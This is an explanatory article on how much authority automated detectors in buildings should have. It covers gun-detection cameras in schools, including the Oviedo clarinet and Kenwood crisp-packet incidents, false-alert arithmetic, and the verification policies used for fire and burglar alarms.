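# How much a building's AI should be allowed to decide when it watches the people inside

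## What it means for a building to decide that something is wrong

Many buildings, including schools, hospitals, railway stations, shops and care homes, now use software to watch the people inside them, partly because no guard can watch hundreds of screens at once. The software takes in camera pictures, or readings from microphones, smoke sensors and door contacts, and reports when the data look like a gun, a fall, a fire or an intruder. Software that uses sensor data to judge whether a certain event is happening is called a *detector*. Some detectors only show a picture to a guard, while others are connected directly to locks, sirens or the police. Public argument about these systems often fails to separate two questions: how far people should trust a detector's judgement, and what that judgement should be allowed to trigger before any person agrees to it.

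### From camera to police car

On the morning of 9 December 2025, a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, carried a clarinet down a hallway on a themed dress-up day. The police report, obtained for WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County ...* (2025), describes the student as wearing camouflage and a tactical vest and holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". Gun-detection software from ZeroEyes, which runs on the school's existing cameras, marked the clarinet as a possible weapon and sent an image to the company's monitoring staff. The company says trained employees review every such image before it goes any further. This image was passed on, police drove to the school, and the school went into lockdown.

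The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes the police response. An officer searched classrooms, found nobody with a weapon and heard no commotion. Meanwhile, dispatchers looked more closely at the image and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found the student in the band room, where children were hiding, asked some questions and took no further action. Police then lifted the lockdown and told the public that it had been a precaution, as WKMG's *Student holding instrument like a gun prompts automated system* (2025) reported the same day.

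Most systems of this kind follow the same steps: sensing, detection, alert, verification, response and, when something has gone wrong, cancellation. An *alert* is a detector's message that an event needs attention. *Verification* is a check of the alert, by a person or a second sensor, before a response starts. The *response* is whatever people or machines then do, from glancing at a screen to sending armed officers. Cancellation helps only if the people responding hear about it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which four Maryland teenagers allege that police detained them at gunpoint over a bag of Doritos after the original alert had been cancelled.

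The word "decide" fits nearly all of these steps. In Oviedo, the software decided that a patch of pixels resembled a gun. A reviewer decided that the resemblance was close enough to involve the police, the dispatchers decided to look again, and the officer decided to end the search. The principal's letter to families reduced all of this to one sentence about how a student held an instrument, which "triggered the Code Red to activate". It mentioned an automated system but no human reviewer.

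ZeroEyes does not accept that anyone made a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post that sending police was better than not sending them, and the school superintendent also held that the system had worked as intended. This is hard to defend as a claim about detection, since there was no gun, but it may be right about the response. Whether a judgement is a good reason to act depends on how likely it is to be correct and how much harm the action could do, not on whether it turns out to be correct.

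### Five levels of authority

How much a building's software may do alone depends on when a person has to step in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known scale for this in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension by separating four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). They pointed out that a system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at the next. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, restated the scale in nine steps and warned against treating the matter as a choice between people in the loop and people out of it.

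For buildings, five levels cover most of what matters.

| Level of authority | What the system may do alone | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Records | Store data for a person to look at later | A shop camera whose footage the owner opens only after a theft |
| 2. Alerts a person | Send a message, and nothing else | A pressure mat that calls a nurse when a patient gets out of bed |
| 3. Acts if a person approves | Prepare a response and wait for a yes | A door-entry system that recognises a visitor and unlocks when the resident presses a button |
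| 4. Acts unless a person cancels in time | Start a response after a delay | A watch that senses a hard fall and calls an ambulance after a countdown |
| 5. Acts at once | Start a response immediately | A lift door that reopens when a hand breaks the light beam |

Levels 3 and 4 correspond to the fifth and sixth steps of Sheridan's later scale. Level 5 merges the last three, which differ in whether the computer reports what it has done. Sheridan's early steps, in which a computer proposes ways of doing a task, have no separate levels here because a building alert seldom offers several options.

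Levels 3 and 4 both give a person the final decision, but if that person is absent, busy or asleep, the system does nothing at level 3 and goes ahead with the response at level 4. This is the purpose of the countdown when someone is lying unconscious after a fall. But a ten-second chance to stop the doors from locking may be of little use to a guard at the far end of a building. Sheridan has a similar worry about whether air traffic controllers who have been doing something else will have time to drop it, take in the situation and act.

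A level of authority therefore describes what a system is permitted to do. It does not guarantee *human oversight*, a person's real ability to understand, check, overrule and stop the system. The Oviedo software was formally at level 2 because it could only alert a reviewer. Chad Marlow, of the American Civil Liberties Union, told the Post that when a computer reports a gun and seconds count, the reviewer will err towards calling it a gun. Researchers call the broader tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking *automation bias*. Where this bias is strong, a level 2 system can behave much like a level 5 system with a short delay.

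### Rare events and false alerts

Detectors fail in two ways. A *false alert* reports an event that is not happening, as with the clarinet. A *missed event* is a real event that triggers no alert. In January 2025 a 17-year-old killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had gun-detecting software on its cameras. The shooter was too far from the cameras for the system to detect the weapon, according to reporting cited by the Post. An *irrelevant alert* is a milder problem. It is technically correct but needs no response, such as a report of an unattended object that is a cleaner's bucket.

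A detector typically produces a score, and its designers choose the score at which it sends an alert. Lowering this threshold means the detector misses fewer events but produces more false alerts. Designers of safety equipment mostly prefer a low threshold. ZeroEyes says it tunes its system first to catch weapons and only then to reduce false alerts, because its analysts filter those out.

How much filtering this leaves them to do depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how often the event actually happens in the place and period being watched. A hypothetical school shows the effect.

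Suppose the school has 100 cameras and a detector checks the feed from each one once a minute for 10 hours a day, or 60,000 checks a day. Even if the detector is very accurate, with only one false alert per 100,000 checks, the school gets 0.6 false alerts a day, or about three in a school week. Suppose also that a real, visible gun appears once in ten years, or 1,800 school days at 180 days a year, and that the detector has a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Over those ten years the school can expect about 1,080 false alerts and 0.95 true ones. The detector's *precision*, the share of its alerts that are correct, is then 0.95 divided by 1,080.95, or roughly 0.09 per cent.

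Catching every gun would raise the detector's precision only from 0.088 per cent to 0.093 per cent. For half the alerts to be true, the false alert rate would have to fall from one in 100,000 judgements to about one in 114 million. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) similarly concludes that the false alert rate limits software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and that the rate needed may be unattainable. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that because collisions are rare, most warnings in cars will be false even if the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

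A larger share of alerts can be correct where the event is common. During the first four months of a pilot in San Jose, California, an outdoor gunshot detector from the company Flock Safety sent police 123 gunfire alerts. According to city data in Northeastern University's *The mystery of AI gunshot detection accuracy is finally unraveling*, 50 per cent of those alerts were confirmed gunfire and 34 per cent were confirmed false, with fireworks, construction and backfiring cars among the likely causes. After the company recalibrated its sensors in July 2023, 81 per cent of alerts were confirmed, 7 per cent were false and 12 per cent were undetermined. For half of its alerts to be correct, the invented school would need a gun in its corridors more often than every second day.

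Precision does not account for missed events, however, so the San Jose figures do not show whether the recalibrated sensors also missed more shots. ZeroEyes publishes a count of more than 1,000 verified dispatches for actual weapons, but nobody can calculate precision from it without knowing how many dispatches were false alarms like the one in Oviedo.

The invented school example treats each judgement as independent, but real errors cluster. A poster or a broom in an awkward corner might set off an alert every minute until someone moves it. There would be far more false alerts, but one check would be enough to dismiss them all.

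Checking alerts before they reach the police changes the results more than any plausible improvement in the detector would. If a reviewer at the hypothetical school rejects 99 of every 100 false alerts and passes 98 per cent of the true ones, about 11 false alerts and 0.93 true ones reach the police in ten years, so just under 8 per cent of those alerts are true. However, the share of guns never reported to the police rises from 5 per cent to about 7.

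### When a response is worth its cost

Precision alone doesn't show that an alert is worthless at 0.09 per cent, or too weak to justify sending armed officers at 8 per cent. Those judgements also depend on the consequences of responding needlessly and of failing to respond to a real event.

Let p be the probability that the event is happening, given the alert and anything else that people know at that moment. Let C be the cost of a needless response, and L the loss from not responding when the event is real. Someone who responds pays C in those cases where nothing is wrong, which comes to (1 − p)C on average. Someone who does not respond pays pL on average. Responding is the better choice when

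(1 − p)C < pL,

and moving the terms around gives

p > C/(C + L).

If one needless armed response counts as one unit of harm (C = 1) and failing to respond to a real gun is 500 times as bad (L = 500), the threshold for sending police is 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent. The average unverified alert at the invented school has a 0.09 per cent chance of being a real gun, which is below that threshold. A needless look at the screen does far less harm. With C = 0.001, the threshold drops to about one in 500,000, and the same alert exceeds it more than 400 times over (assuming that a look which confirms the gun leads to the full response). The alert therefore justifies looking at the screen but not sending police. If a reviewer looks and sees what looks like a gun, p rises to about 8 per cent, and police should go.

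Alaimo's defence of the Oviedo dispatch follows roughly this reasoning. Alaimo told the Post that superintendents and police chiefs want the alert even "if you have a fraction of a doubt". They are right to want it if L is large enough. But on the same numbers, they are also accepting about one needless armed response a year at the invented school, where more than nine in ten dispatches would find no gun.

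The case against sending police on an unverified alert holds only while L is below about 1,140. Under the same rule, someone who put L at 2,000 would have to send armed officers to the school three times a week for ten years. But the rule compares a single response with doing nothing, and usually a reviewer can check the alert first. At L = 2,000, sending police on every alert does 1,080 units of harm over the ten years. Checking first does about 50, even counting the few real guns that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. That advantage shrinks if checking is slow, but ZeroEyes says that its whole process, from detection to dispatch, takes three to five seconds at its fastest. A delay that short would rarely cancel a twentyfold reduction in harm.

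L is the loss that the response would have prevented, which can be much smaller than the harm of the event. Police who arrive after a shooting has stopped prevent little of the harm.

The formula cannot account for the fact that C and L fall on different people. An administrator who holds back and turns out to be wrong will answer for it, whereas a needless dispatch harms the child who faces an armed officer. Amanda Klinger, of the Educator's School Safety Network, pointed out to the Post that armed police searching a school for a shooter are themselves dangerous. A total for the whole school also cannot show whether the same few students bear most of the needless responses. And nobody can justify a particular number for the harm of an hour spent hiding in a band room, or of years growing up under a camera that might mistake one's belongings for a weapon. People who set thresholds put a number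 on these harms anyway, usually without writing it down.

C also changes from one alert to the next. Each false alert makes people a little less likely to believe the next one, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* discusses as the cry-wolf effect. The paper cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with a detector could outperform the person alone only when the false alert rate was fairly low. This weighs against tuning a detector to catch as many events as possible and leaving reviewers to weed out the false alerts. In the extreme case, people stop using the detector. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* reported that a school had switched off a Wi-Fi-based system that kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

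### Scenes that nobody tested

All of this assumes that p is known, but in practice p depends on error rates measured on particular scenes. Those rates are of little use for estimating p in a *novel situation*, meaning an event or setting unlike those the system was built, trained or tested for.

An error rate is an average over the scenes in the test, so a rate of one false alert per 100,000 judgements measured on ordinary school days describes only ordinary school days. Suppose that on one costume day a year the invented school's detector gives a false alert once per 1,000 judgements. That day would bring 60 false alerts, as many as 100 ordinary days. If a real gun is no likelier than usual, an alert on that day is about a hundred times less likely to be true than the same alert the day before, and no one could have learned this from the original test. Similarly, a detector that catches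 95 per cent of guns in staged trials may catch far fewer when people carry them in ways the trials didn't include.

A school can plan for the known limits of its weapon-detection software in a way that it cannot plan for a combination of circumstances nobody has thought of. ZeroEyes, for example, states that its software cannot see concealed or holstered weapons, and that an object must fill at least 0.1 per cent of the frame, in adequate light. On a standard high-definition camera, that is a patch of about 45 by 45 pixels. A school can plan around a size limit like this by adding or moving a camera.

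A child in a tactical vest aiming a clarinet at a door is probably such a combination. It misled the reviewer as well as the software, so adding a human reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem. Everyone in the building knew it was a dress-up day, which would have cleared things up, but perhaps nobody in the monitoring room did. The correction came first from dispatchers who looked again, and then from an officer who could walk into the band room.

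A partial remedy is *deferral*, in which a system passes a case to a person when it is unsure. This helps with an unfamiliar scene only if the scene produces a doubtful score, which it may not. A scene can be new to a detector and still closely match what the detector was built to find. The Oviedo image, in Alaimo's description, strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad".

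## Fire alarms, sprinklers and burglar alarms

Sprinklers release water without anyone's approval, and building owners have accepted this for more than a century. One smoke detector is enough to set off a fire alarm that empties a theatre, and one motion sensor in a burglar alarm used to be enough to bring the police. These devices are much simpler than the software in Oviedo, but they are also detectors, and fire and police services have counted for decades how often they are right. Some are still allowed to act on their own, while others have been restricted.

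### Sprinklers

In the most common sprinkler design, a small glass bulb full of liquid holds a plug in the end of a water pipe. A fire heats the liquid until it expands and breaks the bulb, often at 68°C, and the water pressure pushes out the plug. Each sprinkler head opens only when it gets hot enough, so those far from the fire stay shut. In an ordinary system, neither smoke nor the building's fire alarm can open them. A sprinkler is at level 5 on the scale of authority because it acts at once, and people can stop it only by closing a valve.

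The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes the main US fire codes, records how sprinklers perform. NFPA Journal (2022) reports that from 2015 to 2019 sprinklers operated in 92 per cent of the fires large enough to set them off and were effective in 96 per cent of those, so they were effective in about 88 per cent of such fires overall. In 77 per cent of the fires where sprinklers operated, only one head opened, which keeps the water damage local.

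People cause most sprinkler failures. In an earlier breakdown by NFPA (2017), the system had been shut off in 59 per cent of the cases in which sprinklers failed to operate, and manual intervention accounted for another 17 per cent. Added machinery also seems to make sprinklers less reliable. According to NFPA Journal (2012), wet-pipe systems, which always have water in the pipes, operated effectively in 89 per cent of fires, compared with 76 per cent for dry-pipe systems, which hold back the water until a head opens.

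The rate of accidental discharge is harder to estimate. The sprinkler trade usually quotes odds of one in 16 million per head per year, but this covers only manufacturing defects, not heads hit by ladders or pipes that freeze. Suppose an office block has 1,000 heads and a fire large enough to open one of them every 200 years. At the trade's rate, about 99 per cent of its sprinkler activations would be for real fires. If accidents of all kinds were 50 times as common as defects, the share would still be about 60 per cent, compared with 0.09 per cent for the gun detector in the invented school.

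### The positive alarm sequence

A fire alarm relies on a less direct sign of fire, since steam, dust and stage fog can also set off a smoke detector. The US fire alarm code, NFPA 72, still requires immediate action by default. In *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*, Rietz (2017), a fire alarm designer, explains that horns and strobes must start within 10 seconds of a detector's signal. The code allows a few ways to delay them, but a building needs approval from the local enforcing authority to use one.

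The *positive alarm sequence* is the most carefully designed of these. When the first detector operates, a signal appears at the control panel, and someone has 15 seconds to acknowledge it. If nobody does, the alarm sounds throughout the area it serves. Otherwise, trained staff have 180 seconds to find the cause and reset the system. The alarm sounds if they have not reset it by then, or immediately if a second detector operates before then.

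This is level 4, where the system acts unless a person cancels in time. If the control room is empty, the alarm sounds after only 15 seconds, and even a slow investigation delays it by no more than 195. Pressing the acknowledge button doesn't cancel anything, so if a guard presses it out of habit and then does nothing, the alarm still sounds three minutes later. Rietz describes the 2016 edition of the code. In its autumn issue, NFPA Journal (2022) still listed the sequence among the permitted delays, provided the building has a detailed response plan and official approval.

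The code also has a level 3 option. In a *presignal* system, the first signal goes to a constantly staffed room, and the general alarm can wait until a person there sets it off. The code sets no time limit for that decision. Rietz writes that officials rarely approve such systems and examine them closely when they do, typically for places such as airports where a needless evacuation could hurt people. Officials are much warier of presignal systems than of the positive alarm sequence, in which the alarm goes off if nobody responds.

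A building can also use different levels of authority at different times. A theatre might use the positive alarm sequence during a performance, when smoke effects are likely and trained staff are watching, and return to immediate alarms when it is empty. Rietz warns against using any of these delays to hide a faulty system. If a system keeps giving false alarms, its owner should repair it.

### London's fire engines

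Many fire alarms also summon the fire brigade, and they perform worst at this. Pugsley and Powell (2024), in *Unwanted Fire Call Signals (AFA)*, a report to London's fire commissioner, found that 98 per cent of calls from automatic alarms were false. Only about 0.5 per cent led to a fire that crews had to put out. False alarms of all kinds made up 48 per cent of the incidents London's brigade attended in 2018, compared with an average of 40 per cent in England. Needless trips also risk collisions. Brigade vehicles had 127 on the way to automatic alarms between April 2022 and October 2023.

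London's fire brigade had already tried milder measures. From 2009, control room staff questioned callers before sending an engine. The brigade later billed owners whose buildings had repeated false alarms, but owners disputed the invoices, and it wrote off £373,000 and suspended the charges in 2017. A specialist team also had little effect. The average number of these false alarms was 21 per cent higher from 2019 to 2022 than in the four years before.

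On 29 October 2024, London Fire Brigade stopped attending automatic alarms in most commercial buildings between 7am and 8.30pm unless a person confirms a fire. The brigade said that automatic alarms had produced about 52,000 false alarms in the year to March 2024, and that it wanted to spend the time on fire prevention and training (London Fire Brigade, 2024). At least 42 other UK fire services already had some policy of not attending automatic alarms.

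The exceptions depend more on the possible loss of life than on the chance of a fire. London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* exempts buildings where people sleep, including homes, hotels, hospitals and prisons. It also exempts schools, nurseries, listed buildings and sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances. Underground stations, health centres and data centres are not exempt. If a caller cannot say whether a building is residential, the control room assumes it is and sends a crew.

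Seeing flames or smoke, or smelling burning, counts as confirmation. Water flowing through a sprinkler pipe is also enough to bring a crew. But London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* (2024) explains that several smoke detectors going off together do not necessarily mean there is a fire. So in London a second smoke detector may not bring a crew, although it would end the delay at once under the positive alarm sequence. Both rules can be sensible, because sounding a horn takes far fewer resources than driving a fire engine across a city, and one cloud of steam can set off two detectors.

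In these buildings, the alarm still sounds its own sirens immediately, but during the day it can now summon a fire engine only if a person approves.

Pugsley and Powell tried to count the fires that might grow because of this. They included only fires that someone had to extinguish and that produced a single emergency call, at weekends or at either end of the working day, when commercial buildings may be empty. London had 77 such fires over five years, or about 15 a year, and 19 of them needed hoses. Some of the calls may have come from people, and crews would still have gone to those fires. These counts are more useful than the report's percentages, which divide them by 86,405 emergency calls over five years, although the brigade attended 96,702 incidents in 2020/21 alone.

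The brigade expected its original proposal to save about 10,000 trips a year. If staff can be relied on to report fires during working hours, the proposal would avoid roughly 650 trips for each fire that might get a late response. By the rule in the previous section, sending a crew to every alarm would be worthwhile only if a late arrival did more than about 650 times as much harm as a needless trip. A late arrival might do that much harm at a hotel at night, but probably not at a waste-bin fire in a locked office.

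The consultation drew 261 responses. Half the respondents had no concerns, while 30 per cent expected more risk. But the brigade had consulted on a policy that ended at 6pm. It extended this to 8.30pm afterwards, partly because the later time fitted better with its shift changes.

The Fire Brigades Union objected to a similar plan in *Merseyside fire crews warn delaying response to automatic fire alarms will leave* (2012), predicting that it would leave 290 fires a year to spread. Assist Security Group, which sells guards, complained in Fire Buyer's *London Fire Brigade Announces New Policy* that the London policy also moves work onto building staff. The company is right that staff now have to look for the fire. The brigade tells them not to put themselves in danger while looking, so they may be unable to confirm whether there is one. The policy also depends on somebody making a call, and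 the brigade's own equality assessment found that some minority ethnic business owners may be less likely to contact public services.

The results so far look modest. The brigade attended 47,500 automatic alarm calls in 2025, about 4,500 fewer than the number of false alarms in the year to March 2024. That drop is less than half of what the forecast implied, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same thing. London Fire Brigade's *Key Performance Indicator report* (2025) gives 4,389 false alarms from non-domestic buildings in what appears to be the last quarter of 2025, against a target of 5,000. This measure counts the brigade's trips, so it cannot show whether any fire grew while staff were looking for it.

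### Burglar alarms and the police

Burglar alarms lost their power to summon help before fire alarms did, and more completely. In *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020) estimate that 94 to 99 per cent of police responses to burglar alarms are to false alarms. They cite a British study in which insects set off 30 per cent of alarms and pets 10 per cent.

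By 2000, police in Salt Lake City, Utah, were taking up to 40 minutes to reach an alarm. A delay that long leaves an alarm with little authority, whatever the rules permit. The Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001) describes officers who were growing complacent about alarm calls and risked injury driving to them.

Salt Lake City made the change formal in December 2000 with a policy called *verified response*. A private guard or another witness now has to find signs of a break-in before police go. Officers then treat the call as urgent, which they had not done before. They attended 9,439 alarms in 2000 and 898 in 2001, according to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*. The department counted 8,482 officer hours saved in the first year.

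Police still go straight to panic and robbery alarms, which people set off by hand, even though 99 per cent of those are false too. An alarm is therefore not reliable just because a person triggered it. Police still respond to these alarms because someone could die if they ignored a real one.

It is less clear whether the policy reduced crime. Five years into the policy, the SecurityInfoWatch column *Verified Response Law Isn't Working* complained that the crime rate was no lower. The raw burglary counts support this, with 2,169 in 2000 and 2,172 in 2005. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted mix of similar cities that had no such policy, and found 26 per cent fewer burglaries than the comparison predicted. They do not claim that the policy caused the difference.

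Other cities have had mixed results. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says alarm calls typically fall by around 90 per cent, but only three of the eight cities listed by Blackstone and colleagues came close to that. False alarms fell by 97 per cent in Milwaukee and by 7 per cent in Broomfield, Colorado. Requiring verification has little effect if police still answer unverified alarms, and a senior officer in Broomfield told the researchers that the city let officers do so when they were not busy and rarely fined anyone.

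British police let a machine confirm a burglar alarm. Under a policy that chief officers announced in 2012, they respond only to confirmed alarms, and a second activation that indicates movement inside the building can count as confirmation. A monitored system also needs a police reference number, and repeated false calls count against it, according to NSI, a body that certifies alarm installers. A person looking at a camera can also confirm an alarm. FMJ (2022), a magazine for building managers, reported that changes to the British standard for confirmed alarms gave this method equal status with the older ones.

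A second sensor can make a confirmed alarm much more likely to be real than a single activation. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of first activations are real burglaries, and that a second sensor goes off in 80 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the false ones. About 25 per cent of confirmed alarms would then be real. But one in five real burglaries would get no police response, because the second sensor would miss it. The gain also depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. A cat that walks between the rooms, for example, would set off both.

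The US alarm industry's approach is instead to tell the police how strong the evidence is. It worked with public safety agencies to write a voluntary standard, The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* (2024), which sorts burglar alarms into levels. Staff at a monitoring centre, the company that receives the alarm signals, choose a level from past and live data.

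| Alarm level | What the monitoring centre reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it does not call the police |
| 1 | An alarm, with little or no further information |
| 2 | A person is there, or very probably there, with unknown intent |
| 3 | A confirmed threat to property |
| 4 | A confirmed threat to life |

These levels describe evidence and danger, and are separate from the five levels of authority. Moving from level 1 to level 2 mainly raises the probability that the alarm is worth a visit, while moving from level 3 to level 4 mainly raises the harm of not responding. The level number alone doesn't show whether the probability or the harm has changed. The standard also leaves the response to each police department, so one department could send a car to every level 1 alarm while another ignores them all.

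### Why some devices kept their authority

People may trust these older systems because each one detects a single hazard through a direct physical sign, starts a response that does little harm or can be reversed, and has decades of records behind it. Sprinklers fit most of this description. They respond to heat at the ceiling, which is part of the fire itself, and their record is long and good. The water damage can't be reversed, but it is tolerable because it is usually confined to the area under one head and is much smaller than the damage from a fire.

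Burglar alarms also watch for one hazard and have decades of records, but their record is poor enough that police stopped coming. A motion sensor responds to movement, and the Salt Lake City police point out that it cannot detect criminal intent. Smoke detectors fall in between. Smoke is a fairly direct sign of fire, but enough other things resemble it that whether the alarm alone is sufficient now depends on the response it would trigger. Emptying an office for ten minutes disrupts little, so weak evidence is enough to sound a siren, but it is often not enough to send a fire engine.

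In July 2025, the London Fire Brigade warned building managers about the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms lead people to ignore the siren. This can happen even if no regulator reduces the alarm's authority. The system still acts at once, but people stay at their desks.

The explanation also leaves out who pays for the mistakes. When a sprinkler opens by accident, the building's owner usually has to clean up the water, and so has a reason to maintain the system. When a burglar alarm went off by accident in Salt Lake City, the public paid for the police visit, and the owner paid nothing until the fifth false alarm. Under verified response, guard companies usually charge about $35 a visit. Blackstone and colleagues found that new alarm permits fell by 62 per cent between the five years before the change and the five years after it.

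## Gun-detecting cameras in schools

A gun alert from a school camera rests on weaker evidence than a fire alarm triggered by heat or smoke. The software detects only that something in a picture looks like a gun, and many harmless objects do. The companies that sell these systems therefore send each alert to at least one person before it reaches the police. School districts differ in who that person is and who else receives the picture, and these choices can matter as much as the quality of the software.

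### From the camera to the police

When ZeroEyes' software finds a possible gun on a school's cameras, the image goes to the company's headquarters, where an employee decides whether to raise the alarm. Alaimo, the company's co-founder, told The Washington Post that it hires people with military or police experience for this work because they are "very good at identifying guns". That employee is the person who can stop a false alert before police set off, after which it is up to the dispatchers and officers.

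Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells a competing product called Gun Detect, which also runs on a school's existing cameras. The software looks for people and the objects around them, and estimates how likely it is that an object is a weapon. According to Matthews, Omnilert's own monitoring staff review any image that scores above a set threshold. If they approve it, the school district receives an enlarged picture and often a video clip. School officials then decide whether to call the police, although the system can also notify chosen police staff directly.

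Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced Omnilert in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes a second check, in which safety staff in the district's central office validate or cancel each alert. They notify the police if they validate an alert, and nothing more is supposed to happen if they cancel it. Principals and other administrators receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

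Police were therefore supposed to come only if Omnilert's reviewer and the district's reviewer both saw a threat. But the district was also sending pictures of possible guns to people who had good reason to be frightened, and any of them could call the police without either reviewer's agreement.

Charles County, also in Maryland, installed the same product in the same year but sends alerts only to its security team, so a mistaken alert can reach the police only if that team passes it on. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security there, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts". The team usually checks an alert first and then sends the principal a picture to ask who the student is. If the student was playing with a toy weapon, staff can contact the parents. Stoddard says the district has had no false positives, though that probably depends on how it counts toy guns.

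### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

On a Monday evening in October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County while they waited for a ride home after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged something in Allen's hand as a possible gun. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so Omnilert's monitoring staff verified it and forwarded it to the district within seconds.

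The district's statement gives the times of what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04pm | Omnilert issues the alert for the district to review |
| 7.05–7.06pm | Two district safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
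| 7.23pm | The first police officer arrives |

The district's check worked, and reviewers cancelled the alert in about two minutes. Eleven minutes later, the principal reported the cancelled alert to the resource officer, who passed the report to the precinct because it was after school hours. The officers who went to the school were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description left out that the alert came from software and that three people had rejected it.

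Allen told the Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him. They found the empty Doritos bag. The police department said its officers had acted appropriately on the information they had. That defence is stronger for the officers than for the department, because a department official had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the officers arrived.

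### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints and reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that 15 people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to a video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text saying the alert had been canceled. The principal told them that he or she noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

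The small screen can't be the whole explanation, though. The reviewers cancelled the alert by 7.06pm, and the principal called at 7.17pm. In the about eleven minutes between, the principal could have prevented the response by rechecking the messages or reaching the central office. The principal did try to contact safety staff at some point, according to the inspector general.

When trained staff reset a fire panel during a positive alarm sequence, the horns stay silent because the panel controls them, but cancelling an Omnilert alert just sends another message, which has no effect on anyone who does not read it. The inspector general found that the district loses control over an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. If the principal had noticed the cancellation at 7.18pm, someone would still have had to tell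 the resource officer, the precinct and the officers on the road.

Sending the alert to more people made this kind of failure more likely. Suppose each recipient of a cancelled alert has a one in 10,000 chance of overlooking the cancellation and calling the police. Over 2,000 cancelled alerts, the district should expect three needless police responses if each alert goes to 15 people, compared with 0.2 if it goes to one. Alerting many people can therefore lead to armed responses to cancelled alerts even when the staff are careful.

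Sending alerts to extra people has some value because reviewers in a central office may wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who can see the student, or who has heard a threat that morning, should call the police whatever the reviewers decided. But the Kenwood principal appears to have had no evidence beyond the images, which the reviewers had already rejected. A sensible rule would let anyone call the police about something they have seen or heard themselves, and send all questions about the images back to the reviewers.

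The principal may not have known of any such rule. The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but three days after the incident said that administrators were expected to deal directly with central security staff. The district told the inspector general that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it supplied no attendance logs, so investigators couldn't confirm this. They found that it had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, called on the district to hold the principal fully accountable, with dismissal "if warranted". But the confusion over protocol suggests that much of the fault lay with the district.

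The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app so everyone sees alerts in the same format. The inspector general also recommended that school executives and police train twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators that month.

In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers recommend relying less on memory by sending cancellations automatically into the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Officers would also learn that a call had begun with an AI alert. These changes would have helped at Kenwood only if the dispatcher could have connected a report of a suspicious person with an alert from the same school 13 minutes earlier. The system would therefore need to match calls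 by place and time as well as by what the caller says.

### The bag, the hand and race

Omnilert will not release the image, citing its privacy policy, so people outside the company, the district, the police and the investigation cannot easily judge how bad the original mistake was. Its spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that the image still looks like a gun to most people. Allen, whom police showed the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The three officials who cancelled the alert evidently weren't persuaded that it was a gun, although the accompanying video may have helped them.

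The inspector general's investigators wrote that the perceived threat came from "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and the inspector general rejected the popular account that the software had mistaken a blue crisp packet for a weapon. Allen was holding an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, near the hip or pocket. Matthews reports that the investigators also mentioned the object's reflective properties. BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student’s Bag of Chips for Weapon* quotes Allen's own description from a local television interview, "two hands and one finger out".

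These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, since all of them are consistent with a shiny object sticking out of a hand at an awkward angle. But it matters whether the bag or the hand contributed more to the alert. If it was the bag, Omnilert could train its software on many more pictures of snack packets. If it was the hand, almost anything a teenager carries, including a phone, could cause the same alert.

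Allen and his three friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes race played a part. Davis doubts that the software works fairly on people with dark skin, and asks whether the principal would have contacted the authorities about a group of white students. The inspector general found no evidence of bias in the system, reasoning that it does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object.

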